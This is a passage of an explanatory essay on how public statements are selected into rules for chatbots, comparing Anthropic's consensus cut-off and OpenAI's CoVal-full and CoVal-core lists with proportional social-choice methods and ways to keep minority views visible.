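Anthropic set the cut-off of 0.723 by counting 95 different ideas in its own constitution and going down the ranked public statements until it had the same number. The cut-off did not reflect a judgement about how much public support a rule needs, and more of the public's statements would have been included if Anthropic's constitution had contained more ideas. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off.

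This made sense because Anthropic wanted to compare models trained on the two lists, and a public list of very different length might have caused problems in training or made the comparison less fair. But an organiser who isn't making such a comparison has no reason to copy the cut-off.

Anthropic also considered keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more weight in training. A statement with 85% support in both groups would then have counted slightly less than one with 86%, instead of being excluded. When drafters write the final text, as they now do at both companies, they can read the whole ranked list and don't need a strict cut-off.

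### OpenAI's full and short lists

OpenAI's project shows more directly the effect of cutting criteria, because Hitzig and colleagues released two versions of the set that participants rated and wrote. CoVal-full keeps all the criteria left after cleaning, an average of 15.4 for each request to the chatbot, while CoVal-core keeps up to four per request.

Hitzig and colleagues made CoVal-core using language models and human review. They reworded each criterion as something a model should do, merged those that meant the same thing and adjusted their scores. They then chose the criteria with the highest average ratings that did not conflict with or repeat one another. About 95% of requests ended up with four criteria.

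One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. CoVal-full includes one criterion that the chatbot should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another that it should give relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core omits both. Its criteria are a neutral tone, sourced facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. A developer who reads only this shorter version would not know that participants disagreed about whether the chatbot should bring up religion.

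Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. The rule against conflicting criteria makes this likely, because when two criteria conflict, at most one can stay, normally the one with the higher rating.

Yet the short version, CoVal-core, predicted people's preferences as well as CoVal-full did. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked three answers to each of up to 20 requests, and Hitzig and colleagues averaged these rankings into a single crowd ranking for each request. CoVal-full put two answers in the same order as the crowd for 75% of pairs, and CoVal-core did so for 76%. Both versions matched individual people's choices a little over 60% of the time.

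These figures don't measure what minorities lost, because the crowd ranking is an average. Suppose 12 people prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. The crowd ranking will probably put A first, so a set of criteria that ignores the four people counts as correct and one that sides with them counts as wrong. The comparison with individuals does include those four people, but we can't tell from an overall figure of 60% whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on the same people.

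The choice of answers also made a loss hard to detect. The three answers were the crowd's earlier favourite and two rewrites of it, so they probably did not include one that a minority would have preferred. In the original study, where the four answers represented different opinions, CoVal-full agreed with the crowd on 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%. That small advantage is only weak evidence, because the same participants had also written many of the criteria.

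A better test would offer answers that appeal to different groups and report accuracy separately for people who often disagree with the crowd. If CoVal-core did worse than CoVal-full for them, the difference would show how much accuracy they lost with the shorter list. Hitzig and colleagues themselves recommend reporting results by subgroup when opinions are divided.

When OpenAI used participants' feedback to revise its Model Spec, it also focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements to future research. In one method, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent,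 which the automated method missed. Reading people's reasons can therefore reveal concerns that are not apparent from their rankings.

### Choosing a proportional list

An organiser can choose a set of statements that represents different people, instead of looking for statements that everyone accepts. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) treats this as electing a committee, with statements as the candidates. If *n* people fill a list of *k* places, a group of *n*/*k* people who support the same statement is large enough to deserve a place. With Anthropic's 1,002 participants and 75 principles, 14 people would be enough.

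The basic requirement, justified representation, is easy to satisfy because a list violates it only if nobody in such a group agrees with any statement on the list. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should be honest, so one statement about honesty would leave hardly anyone unrepresented. The rest of the list could then be whatever the majority likes.

A list that meets the basic requirement can also mislead readers about the size of each side. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people with one opinion and one person with the opposite opinion. A list with one statement from each side meets the requirement but makes the sides look equal. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns the same number of people to each place on the list, so the nine would get nine-tenths of the places.

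Boehmer and colleagues' method also accounts for how strongly people support a statement. It first selects statements with enough strong supporters and assigns those supporters to them, then repeats the process with weaker support for everyone who remains. An organiser can do something similar by asking participants to vote on every statement and then mark the one that matters most to them.

In this invented example, 100 people vote on six statements, and the list has room for four. The software has found one opinion group of 70 and another of 30.

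| "A chatbot should…" | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | GAC | Most important to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | 68 | 29 | 0.94 | 30 people |
| be polite | 67 | 28 | 0.89 | 5 |
| be easy to understand | 65 | 28 | 0.87 | 5 |
| admit its mistakes | 63 | 27 | 0.81 | 8 |
| never imitate a user's dead relative | 42 | 30 | 0.60 | 26 |
| help with any legal request without lecturing | 63 | 12 | 0.36 | 26 |

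(The scores leave out the correction for early votes.)

GAC selects the first four statements. All are reasonable, but a developer could have guessed them without asking anyone, and only 48 people have one of them as their top priority.

Under the proportional rule, each place represents 25 people. Truthfulness gets a place because 30 people consider it most important. The statements about dead relatives and lecturing get places with 26 each. The 25 people still without a place are those who marked politeness, clarity or mistakes, plus the few left over from the first three statements. If all 25 agree that a chatbot should be polite, and fewer agree with the statement about clarity or the one about mistakes, politeness takes the fourth place.

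The second list includes two ideas that the first leaves out, but it also includes the rule about lecturing, which 18 of the 30 people in the smaller group did not support. GAC would have excluded that rule. A proportional list therefore works well as a record of what different people want, but less well as a set of rules to train on directly. It can even contain statements that contradict each other, which a drafter has to resolve.

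The evidence for proportional methods is encouraging. Boehmer and colleagues report that an earlier pilot used one to produce five statements summarising the views of hundreds of Americans on chatbot personalisation. A language model writes new statements and predicts who would support them, so they need not be in participants' own words. Gelauff describes a randomised trial by Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

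Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several selection rules on real data and found that none was best on every measure. For short lists of one to five statements, a rule that combined balanced representation with variety offered the best compromise. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) shows that requiring a list to be representative lowers its overall score only slightly when people fall into a few groups whose members think alike.

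### Making room for rare views

A proportional rule can still miss a very small minority. In the example, eight people cared most about admitting mistakes, fewer than the 25 needed for a place. Neither rule would select a view that only one person expresses, even if that person has noticed a serious danger that everyone else missed.

Organisers can reserve some places for minority statements that failed the vote, perhaps ten on a list of 75. Two readers could search the failed statements for specific concerns missing from the main list, using criteria published in advance. Choosing at random would give staff less control, but it would waste places on jokes and on statements that are rare because they make little sense, such as a proposal from one of Anthropic's participants that AI should be an ordained minister.

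Putting a statement on the reserved list should only require a drafter to consider it and give a reason for using or rejecting it, because some rare views are harmful or impractical. The drafter may also find that a rare concern fits into a popular rule as an exception that many people might accept if they saw it.

Publishing dissent helps keep minority views visible when disagreements are larger. Beside each selected statement, the organiser can show how many people in each group agreed and the main objection. A separate list can pair conflicting statements, such as those on individual liberty and the common good. Releasing the full data, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, also lets other researchers apply a different selection rule and see which excluded statements would be selected. But few readers will do that work, so the main disagreements belong in the report itself.

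People who wrote the original statements should also have a chance to check the merged wording. Neither company reported doing this. For Anthropic's list, it would have meant asking at most about 70 of the 1,002 participants what the merged sentences left out. The participant who asked for both sides of the political spectrum might well have noticed that the merged wording no longer mentioned politics. A new sample could then have voted on the corrected wording, since the old votes applied to different sentences.
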